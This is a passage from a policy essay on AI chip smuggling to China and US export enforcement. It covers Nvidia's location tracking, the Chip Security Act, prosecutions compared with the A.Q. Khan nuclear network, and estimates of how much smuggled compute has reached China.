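Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and server data to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations. It already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia has also announced a new compliance chief, who will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

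Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia, or to show that a chip is in a particular building.

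The requirement should help most with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia, because they have something to lose by ignoring it. It will help less with a reseller who never intended to run the servers. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which is a concern after Megaspeed. The software would be a more convincing check if BIS received the location data directly and compared it with export records.

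### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip had been diverted. The requirement would not seem to cover chips already abroad until they moved again.

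The department could choose the mechanism, such as timed replies, company attestations or "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives the owner time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the point is good. The New York defendants allegedly fooled roughly this kind of check, with scheduled audits of labelled boxes.

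The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but it announced its own requirement within three weeks, so the claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak.

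Objections about security and privacy are harder to dismiss. Any function that lets an outsider contact a chip gives hackers something to attack. A signed reply to a timed message adds a fairly small risk, while a remote off switch would add a much larger one. An operator also may not want an American company or government to know how it uses its machines. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and the reply time, so a law could forbid collecting anything else. Fleet Intelligence also gathers data from the servers.

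Tracking might also reduce American companies' sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Buyers elsewhere may have similar worries about hardware that reports to the United States. But many foreign cloud companies will soon have to accept tracking from Nvidia, so a law requiring it would probably reduce sales less than it would have a year ago. The law would also bind Nvidia's American competitors, which would otherwise gain by not tracking.

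The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on this one, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose text is dated 8 December.

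### Who would follow up the alarms

A missing reply or a late chip is only a sign that something may be wrong. Someone then has to visit, and BIS has few people to send. In 2024 it reportedly had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal year 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because the bureau's technology is outdated.

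Regular visits would not need a large staff, though. If two inspectors spent a week at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects twice a year, they would do 468 weeks of work, enough for about ten full-time inspectors. Even at $500,000 a year per inspector, a generous estimate for an overseas posting, the visits would cost about $5 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the budget request. This leaves out smaller sites, warehouses and the work of maintaining a register, but it suggests that BIS could afford far more visits than it makes.

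Avellar and Grunewald would rather spread the work among exporters and independent auditors and keep site visits for risky cases. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no such system exists yet. The auditors in the New York case worked for the server maker, where prosecutors say two of the alleged conspirators held senior positions. An accredited auditor should therefore report to BIS, and the seller should have no say in who the auditor is or when the visit takes place.

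Delay checks could help BIS decide where to send its inspectors first. If 200 servers in a Malaysian data centre stopped replying on the same day, an officer in the region could ask to see them that week. The officer would still need someone to let them in, but could at least give Malaysian officials a company name.

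## Infiltrating and prosecuting the networks

A company name is enough to start an investigation, but a prosecutor has to prove that particular people knew where the goods were going. The shipping papers rarely help, because the smugglers wrote them to look innocent. Investigators need evidence the suspects meant to keep private, or an insider who will talk.

### What a case is made of

According to the Los Angeles Times, the South African case against Tradefin, the workshop that built Libya's uranium pipework, began with a lathe that American investigators found in Libya and the trade records that went with it. By then Tahir had told Malaysian police a great deal about the network, but he had left out South Africa.

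In December 2003 the Americans asked South Africa to investigate. At first the police found only that a lathe had arrived from Dubai and later been returned. Their questions alarmed Wisser, who urged Meyer, the workshop's owner, to melt down the steel and put the drawings on "an Easter bonfire". Meyer refused, partly because he considered the system a work of art. When police raided the workshop nine months after the American request, they found all 11 containers, five trunks of documents and a videotape of the inside of Khan's laboratory.

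Police arrested Meyer, who had built the system, the next day. He soon agreed to give evidence against Wisser and Geiges, who had brought him the order, in exchange for the dismissal of his own charges. The payments also left a trail. Wisser had received his $1 million commission in three instalments, through accounts in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein, while his former wife's lawyers were searching worldwide for his assets.

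Chip investigators use much the same evidence, but they find it on phones instead of in trunks. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas case, prosecutors also cited wire transfers from China. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against Fanyue Gong dates the start of the alleged conspiracy to November 2023, two years before prosecutors announced the case. Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in October 2025, has agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence for it, according to Covering Katy News. His plea stayed sealed for about two months, which probably helped investigators approach the other suspects before those suspects knew he had talked.

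Company tip-offs can start a case earlier, as they may have done with the servers ordered in the names of Thai companies. But they are less reliable when the company's own staff are involved. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over sales of AI servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers. Some of the other defendants worked for Super Micro. A colleague who noticed something odd would have needed a way to report it without going through the managers.

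### Paying informants

The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give such a colleague a reason to go straight to the government by offering a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. In 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Under the bill, an informant in a case of that size would receive $30 million to $90 million.

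The reward would be much less tempting to someone inside a front company. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Houston saying that Hsu's company, Hao Global, had "virtually no assets or resources". A reward of thirty percent of the fine is worth nothing if the fine can't be collected. A warehouse worker would need a fixed payment, and a participant in the smuggling would probably care more about leniency than money.

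Paying informants a percentage of the fine also gives them a reason to delay reporting, because the fine grows with every shipment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a similar scheme for financial fraud, can reduce a reward if the informant delayed unreasonably. An export scheme would need the same rule, since the chips are hard to recover once they reach China.

### Inside the Khan network

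The CIA's most important known source in the Khan network was Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who set up the machine tools at the SCOPE factory in Malaysia. The agency reportedly recruited him around 2000, and his father Friedrich and brother Marco later cooperated as well. William Broad and David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2008 that the agency had paid the family as much as $10 million, some of it in a suitcase of cash.

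The CIA used front companies too. In June 2003 Marco Tinner reportedly signed a $1 million contract with one, Big Black River Technologies, which made the payment look like ordinary business. *Fallout* (2011), a book by the journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, describes how a CIA team searched Marco's home in Switzerland that month and copied his computer files, which included designs for nuclear weapons.

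If these accounts are right, a CIA source helped make the parts that four governments later intercepted on the BBC China. Urs told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the Americans about the cargo. Being an informant could be another explanation for his odd behaviour at the factory, because an informant would have wanted the drawings and hard disk he took.

An insider can also arrange for the goods to fail. Broad and Sanger reported that inspectors in Iran and Libya found vacuum pumps altered to break down. Iranian officials blamed tampered power supplies from Turkey for destroying about 50 centrifuges in 2006. Sabotage lets investigators keep watching a shipment without giving the buyer reliable goods, but it stops working once he learns to test what he buys.

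### Whether to arrest or keep watching

Governments had faced this choice with Khan almost from the start. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to act against Khan, in 1975 and 1986, because it wanted to follow him. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, the first request came when Khan had blueprints but was still working as a translator, and arresting him then might have prevented what followed.

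The later decision to wait is easier to defend. Britain's Butler inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction reported in 2004 that analysts saw the first signs of sales to a customer, probably Libya, by April 2000. By July 2002 they had concluded that the network was central to Libya's nuclear programme. An arrest in 2000 would have removed perhaps one engineer or workshop, which the network could have replaced. It would also have warned Khan and Tahir, whom the Americans could not arrest in Pakistan or Dubai without help.

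Waiting let the agencies map the suppliers and gather proof that Musharraf could not easily dismiss. It also led to the seizure that put pressure on Libya's government during negotiations. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, described the operation in 2004 as a great success, and Libya gave up its programme without ever running a centrifuge plant.

Collins and Frantz argue that the agencies waited far too long. After April 2000, Libya received its two sample P2 centrifuges, most of its uranium hexafluoride and the weapon design. SCOPE made all its shipments after Urs Tinner began working there. Libya never got the rotors, but that was partly luck, since Tradefin had a lathe to make them and lacked only the steel.

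I would separate the machines from the paper — or rather, the agencies should have.

Inspectors could fly Libya's equipment out, but nobody could recover every copy of an electronic drawing. Waiting to act was probably worth the risk for the machines and probably not for the designs, although the agencies may not have known about the designs until late. In *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker object more broadly that successes against proliferation have too often depended on a "last line of defense" such as intelligence operations. By the time a government has to rely on such an operation, it has lost its chance to stop the trade by refusing an export licence.

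Chip investigators have less reason to wait. Unlike a centrifuge missing its rotors, a server works as soon as someone plugs it in. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks. If that took six weeks, investigators would have let through about $85 million of servers, or roughly 280 machines, for each further week they watched.

Even brief surveillance can be useful. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. Agents can use a tracker to find the warehouse and the next forwarder within days, then stop the following shipment without having to trust an informant for three years.

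Prosecutors also need a way to use what intelligence agencies know. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets American judges approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence. More often, investigators use the intelligence as a lead and then collect the same facts again with warrants and subpoenas. This is easier in the chip cases than it was with Khan, because many of the bank accounts, warehouses and phones are in the United States.

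### What happened to Khan's associates

Khan never stood trial. After his pardon in 2004, the government confined him to his house in Islamabad. A court declared him a free man in February 2009, but the authorities kept restricting his movements. Malaysia held Tahir without trial until June 2008, then released him. It had no suitable offence to charge him with, since it did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010.

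Foreign courts could not compel either man to testify, which made every other case harder. Swiss police arrested Gotthard Lerch in November 2004 on a German warrant for allegedly receiving $4.25 million to help Libya. His first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence the defence had not received. In 2008 a court in Stuttgart convicted him after a plea deal and sentenced him to five and a half years, with credit for his time in custody.

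The Swiss case against the Tinners suffered most from secrecy. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of the investigators' files, saying it wanted to keep the weapon designs from spreading. Critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the CIA. Some copies turned up later, but the court never held a full trial. In 2012 it accepted a plea deal that gave Urs 50 months, Marco 41 months and Friedrich a suspended 24-month sentence. The brothers had already spent years in pretrial custody, so none of the three went back to prison.

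Urs's treatment gave others little reason to become informants. He spent more than four years in detention, about as long as Tahir, and probably longer than any of the men who had not helped the CIA.

South Africa had the strongest physical evidence of any of the prosecutions, the containers, as well as Meyer's testimony. Wisser still avoided prison. He received an 18-year suspended sentence with three years of house arrest, and forfeited several million rand and euros. Geiges, who was seriously ill, received a 13-year suspended sentence in 2008. Both had pleaded guilty, which spared the state a long trial involving nuclear secrets.

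A Dutch court sentenced Henk Slebos in 2005 to a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, for exports to Pakistan. Dutch law, like most of the national laws involved, punished particular shipments made without the right licence, so a judge considering a few consignments of industrial goods had little basis for sentencing a man as a supplier to a nuclear weapons programme.

### What has happened to the chip defendants

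Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer" in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea explains why the new indictment in December did not name him. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts, covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice.

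Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, pleaded not guilty in April. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Patel also describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers for the dummy servers. Sun could explain the footage to a jury, but no public record shows that he has agreed to testify.

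The table gives the latest reported position in each case. It includes only one prison sentence, and no acquittals, dismissals or final forfeiture orders.

| Case | Defendants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| | Yih-Shyan Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| | Ruei-Tsang Chang, Shuwei Shao | At large |
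| Gatekeeper, Texas | Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; sentencing set for February 2026 |
| | Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Brian Raymond, Jing Chen | Charged in November 2025 |
| Thai companies | Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Charged in March 2026 |
| EarthMade, California | Greg Lui | Arrested in October 2026 on three counts |
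| ALX Solutions, California | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Charged in August 2025 |
| California export conspiracy | A Chinese national | Sentenced in June 2026 to a year and a day |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | Charged in August 2026 |
| Singapore | Three men | Charged with fraud in February 2025 |

*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports the sentence of a year and a day. Prosecutors brought that case in the same federal district as the ALX case, but this alone does not connect them. One sentence is weak evidence of what Hsu or Sun will receive, since their schemes were probably much larger. Still, the sentence is far below the 20-year maximum that the Justice Department often mentions when it announces charges.

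Defence lawyers can also argue that the government now allows sales of some of the same chips to China, a defence that Khan's suppliers lacked. The Wire China points out that officials announced the Gatekeeper case on the same day that President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and the government has since approved hundreds of thousands of them, so a judge may find it hard to treat an unlicensed sale as a grave threat to national security. Prosecutors can reply that a licensed sale goes to a known customer and that Hsu's did not.

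### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler gains G if his scheme succeeds and loses F if the authorities catch him. If the probability of being caught is *p*, his expected profit is (1 − *p*)G − *p*F, which is negative only when *p* exceeds G/(G+F).

Some of the figures come from the Gatekeeper case. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, most of which presumably paid for chips. If they kept a tenth of it, G was $5 million. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* puts the company's maximum fine at twice its gross gain, which would be $10 million here. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison for smuggling. The table assumes that the court also confiscates the profit, and that a smuggler would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison.

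| What the smuggler loses | F | Chance of detection needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| The assets of a shell company, worth $100,000 | $0.1 million | 98 percent |
| One year in prison | $1 million | 83 percent |
| A fine of twice the gain, paid in full | $10 million | 33 percent |
| The same fine and ten years in prison | $20 million | 20 percent |

The maximum fine is a weak deterrent for a company with almost no assets, because the government could collect little of it. If the court let the smuggler keep his profit, even a fine paid in full would deter him only when the chance of detection exceeded 50 percent. Confiscating the profit therefore matters a good deal, and investigators need to find the money before the smuggler moves it abroad.

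A prison term is harder to avoid than a fine, but a long one may deter less than the table implies. Many people care little about a punishment that may come years later, and Lui was arrested two and a half years after his alleged order for 27 servers. Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of punishment deters crime better than a longer sentence. On these figures, the authorities would also do better to make three-year sentences routine than to threaten ten years but impose only one year.

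Most smugglers make more than one shipment. ALX allegedly made at least 21. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of getting all 21 through would have been only about 34 percent. But a smuggler deciding whether to send the next shipment weighs its profit against a 5 percent risk. He may reasonably go ahead every time, especially if he has already moved his earlier profits out of reach.

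The calculation also covers only the middleman, and middlemen are easier to replace than they were in Khan's day. Khan's engineers had spent decades learning who could make centrifuge parts, whereas the chip defendants include a man who sold fitness electronics and the owners of a supposed property company. If prosecutors jail one broker, the buyer can offer the next one a somewhat larger commission.

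The buyer in China risks little except his money. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so American prosecutors can charge someone like Shao but must wait for him to travel abroad. For such a buyer, seizures work roughly like a tax. If the authorities seize one server in five and he gets no refund, he pays for 1.25 servers for each one that arrives, and a company that badly wants the chips may accept the extra cost.

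Insiders at chip and server companies have the most to lose, because they have careers, shares and homes in places where police can reach them. They are also harder to replace, because few people can get an order for several hundred servers approved. Chang is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States either, but the Keelung prosecutors have shown that Taiwan will bring such cases itself, even against a manager at Nvidia.

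## Estimating how much gets through and how much time controls buy

The number of defendants in chip-smuggling cases has grown quickly since 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether the controls are working. The number of cases depends on both how much people smuggle and how often the authorities catch them. Suppose customs officers seize ten shipments in one year and twenty in the next. If smuggling attempts doubled from 100 to 200, officers still caught one in ten, and the number of shipments that got through rose from 90 to 180. If there were 100 attempts in both years, the share officers caught doubled, and the number that got through fell from 90 to 80.

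Court cases also come late. The largest US cases announced in 2026 concern orders placed between 2023 and 2025, so they reveal little about what smugglers are doing now.

Seizures would be more informative if officers selected consignments at random. If they opened 1,000 out of 50,000 similar consignments and found smuggled servers in two, they could estimate that about 100 of the 50,000 contained them. If a tip led them to the same two consignments, they would learn almost nothing about how many of the others did.

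### Counting chips from both ends

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from indictments, press reports and Chinese sales listings. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total thousands of times, each time picking random values for the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. They simulated shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies buying in bulk and sending part of the order on to China. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers have reason to exaggerate.

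Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published the most detailed estimate so far of smuggled computing power in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The paper measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. Its median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

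Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first starts with a list of alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discount that total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divide by the share of smuggling that is discovered. Suppose the discounts leave 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, the true total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if a tenth is discovered, and less than 190,000 if four fifths is.

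That share is the biggest source of uncertainty, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 25 percent, influenced by research on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60.

The Super Micro scheme and the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed make up almost nine tenths of the list. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The list may also count some servers twice, because Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro case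 as separate, and the December indictment has since linked Megaspeed to that case.

Epoch AI's list may also leave out many chips. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report relies on two people who know her. Epoch AI's list totals about 157,000 chips. If the report is right, this one network of deals could have been larger than everything the researchers had found by April, even if the two counts overlap.

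Epoch AI's second method starts from the sellers in China, who are easier for journalists to find because they have to advertise. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them. If 75 sellers each sell 1,600 chips a year, both figures near the middle of the ranges for 2024, they sell 120,000 in total. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, about 146,000 chips are smuggled a year.

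ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts all the computing power available to China, gives a lower median for smuggling, 452,000 H100-equivalents. Its median for 2025 alone was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, which raised it by 30 percent to 312,000. The estimate therefore depends partly on how much smuggling prosecutors have found.

The table gives each estimate as a share of China's computing power. Some shares come from combining the sources' figures. The last column also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1 million H100-equivalents.

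| Estimate | Amount smuggled | Share of computing power inside China | Share including rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 10 percent of training capacity acquired that year (1 to 40 percent) | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk, to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | About 25 percent | About 16 percent |
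| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About a third (19 to 57 percent) | About 23 percent |

The three medians are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's ranges for the number and size of sellers. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the later estimates probably share some of the error. Even so, smuggling is a substantial source of China's computing power in all three estimates, and it would be trivial only if the detection rate were very high.

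### What customs records add

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on prosecutors or journalists. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 85,000 chips. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

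But import and export records rarely match even in honest trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

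Nanos and colleagues use price to separate the two kinds. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 and say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China in total. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s, almost twice Epoch AI's median. Their total includes 2026, and it is hard to check because they reserve much of the data behind it for paying customers. But the price evidence is good, and it suggests that smuggling did not fade after the arrests began.

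Smuggling can increase without China getting more chips. Before April 2025, Chinese companies had lawfully imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months after the United States restricted the H20. Smuggling probably rose because the lawful supply had stopped, and the extra smuggled chips may have replaced only part of that supply.

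### Three hundred démarches

Nobody has yet measured how much time the chip controls have gained, but there is an official estimate for centrifuges. In August 1981 Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the campaign that followed the inverter affair, in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*. Since November 1978 the United States had sent about 300 démarches (formal diplomatic requests) asking governments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East to stop particular sales. According to the Wilson Center, the agency credited the resulting controls with a "two-year delay" in Pakistan's enrichment programme.

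The campaign could delay Pakistan by forcing it to make a part itself, even if it could not deny the part for ever. Making parts took time because the country was short of experienced engineers and managers. Intelligence agencies passed on details of pending orders almost daily, and diplomats used them to ask for specific orders to be refused. These requests stopped centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and some bellows from France. West Germany stopped inverters and other equipment only after a series of démarches.

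About 1,000 French bellows still got through. A bellows is a thin, flexible metal joint that connects the sections of a rotor and lets the rotor bend slightly as it speeds up. A P1 rotor has three, so 1,000 was enough for roughly 330 machines. Even a few hundred machines would have helped Pakistan's engineers learn to run a cascade, and the engineers could also copy the bellows.

There are good reasons to distrust the two-year figure. Williamson's agency helped write the démarches and was judging its own work. The count of 300 requests measures effort rather than delay. The delay itself is estimated against a hypothetical programme in which Pakistan could buy freely. Broken machines and inexperienced staff would have slowed the work even if Pakistan had had every part. In December 1978 the CIA had warned that the "best efforts" to stop Pakistan were not enough and that Pakistan might still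 get the main missing components.

However, Williamson was writing for a working group of intelligence officials, who knew the subject and could have contradicted him. He listed specific goods that suppliers had refused to send, acknowledged the bellows, and reported less success against Pakistan's plutonium programme. An agency that only wanted praise would probably have left those failures out. The refusals very likely caused some delay, but the two-year estimate is better treated as an informed guess than a measurement.

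How a government uses the time also matters. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years, because it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The aid weakened the pressure on Pakistan just as its enrichment plant was growing. Pakistan went on to build the bomb and tested it in 1998.

### A fixed minimum and a matter of degree

A bomb takes a minimum amount of enriched uranium. A state with a tenth of that has no bomb, whereas a company with a tenth of the chips it wanted can still train a smaller model or serve fewer customers. Enforcers who stop most centrifuge parts may therefore fail completely if the parts that get through can still enrich enough uranium, but every AI server they stop leaves the buyer with less computing power. On this argument, partial enforcement is much more useful for chips than for centrifuges.

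The Khan cases support only part of this. The minimum helped enforcers in Libya, where the lack of rotors made the other parts useless. Even when parts get through, the buyer may still need years to reach the minimum. Iran's 500 used P1 centrifuges would have needed about four years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Once a country has its first bomb, how many more it can make is also a matter of degree.

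Computing power also has a rough minimum, because a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips to finish within months. With a quarter of the chips, training would take about four times as long, and the company's rivals would have moved on. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates the roughly 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. But those chips would not work as a supercomputer if they were scattered among dozens of buyers. Enforcers may therefore gain more by stopping one order of 10,000 chips than a hundred orders of 100.

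The strongest reason to think chip controls can recover from a leak is that chips become obsolete. Khan copied centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s and was still selling machines based on them 25 years later. Owning a chip reveals almost nothing about how to make another, and the chip loses value as better ones appear. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so a buyer with a stockpile of H100s would need newer chips to keep pace. Each new generation therefore gives enforcers another chance to block supplies, which they never had once the centrifuge designs leaked.

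But what a company gains from the chips can outlast them. It can copy a trained model as easily as Khan's associates copied a drawing, and its engineers keep what they learned. If a few months of access are enough to build a model with serious military uses, the chips' later decline matters little. For most commercial uses, however, the advantage fades quickly because customers want the newest model.

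### When enforcement stops 30 percent

Suppose smugglers try to send 400,000 H100-equivalents to China in a year, and China gets another 600,000 from domestic factories and lawful imports. If the authorities stop 30 percent of the smuggled supply, 280,000 get through. China's total new supply falls by 12 percent, from 1 million to 880,000.

The price of smuggled chips also rises. If buyers get no refund for seized goods, a $300,000 server costs them nearly $430,000 before the smuggler's commission. The effect on China's supply depends on how buyers respond to the higher price.

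We can also measure a shortfall as a delay. If China's supply would otherwise double every year, a supply at only a share *s* of that level is log₂(1/*s*) years behind. For example, a supply at 88 percent of that level is about two months behind. The table compares several responses.

| Buyers' response | Chips ordered from smugglers | Smuggled chips that arrive | Total new supply | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
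| No enforcement | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| Spend the same money | 400,000 | 280,000 | 880,000 | 2 months |
| Order more until the original number arrives | 571,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| Abandon a quarter of the orders | 300,000 | 210,000 | 810,000 | 4 months |
| Spend the same and replace half the shortfall with extra domestic chips | 400,000 | 280,000 | 940,000 | 1 month |

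In the third row, enforcement costs the buyers about $6.4 billion a year but doesn't reduce the number of chips they get. A buyer with a lot of money and few alternatives may well pay the extra. Buying this way gets harder as orders grow, because smugglers have to find more willing sellers and more companies to pose as customers. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so many buyers can evidently pay somewhat more.

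In this example, even perfect enforcement would leave China with 600,000 chips a year and create a lag of only about nine months. A two-year lag would require cutting the total supply to a quarter. Smuggling controls alone could not do that while the lawful and domestic routes supplied more than half the chips.

Lawful imports could outweigh any gain from better policing. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number looks high compared with Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter, which would amount to roughly 70,000 chips. If it is right, Beijing could let in almost as much computing power by approving the imports as Epoch AI estimates smugglers have moved in total.

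Domestic factories are a weaker substitute, at least for now. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, although its chips may perform worse in practice. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, with a possible drop to about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Chinese buyers can't replace many smuggled chips this year if Huawei has no more to sell, but over several years, higher prices give Chinese manufacturers more money to expand.

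Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the combined effect of robust enforcement against smuggling, closing off rented chips and withdrawing the H200 licences. It finds that these measures would widen the US lead over China in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, though only part of that gain would come from stopping smugglers. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. This wide range suggests that the effect of enforcement is more certain for the next two years than for the end of the decade.

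### What honest traders pay

The controls also slow down people who don't intend to smuggle. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, which should spare some ordinary businesses. But Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro have told South-East Asian customers they cannot ship servers already on order, and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

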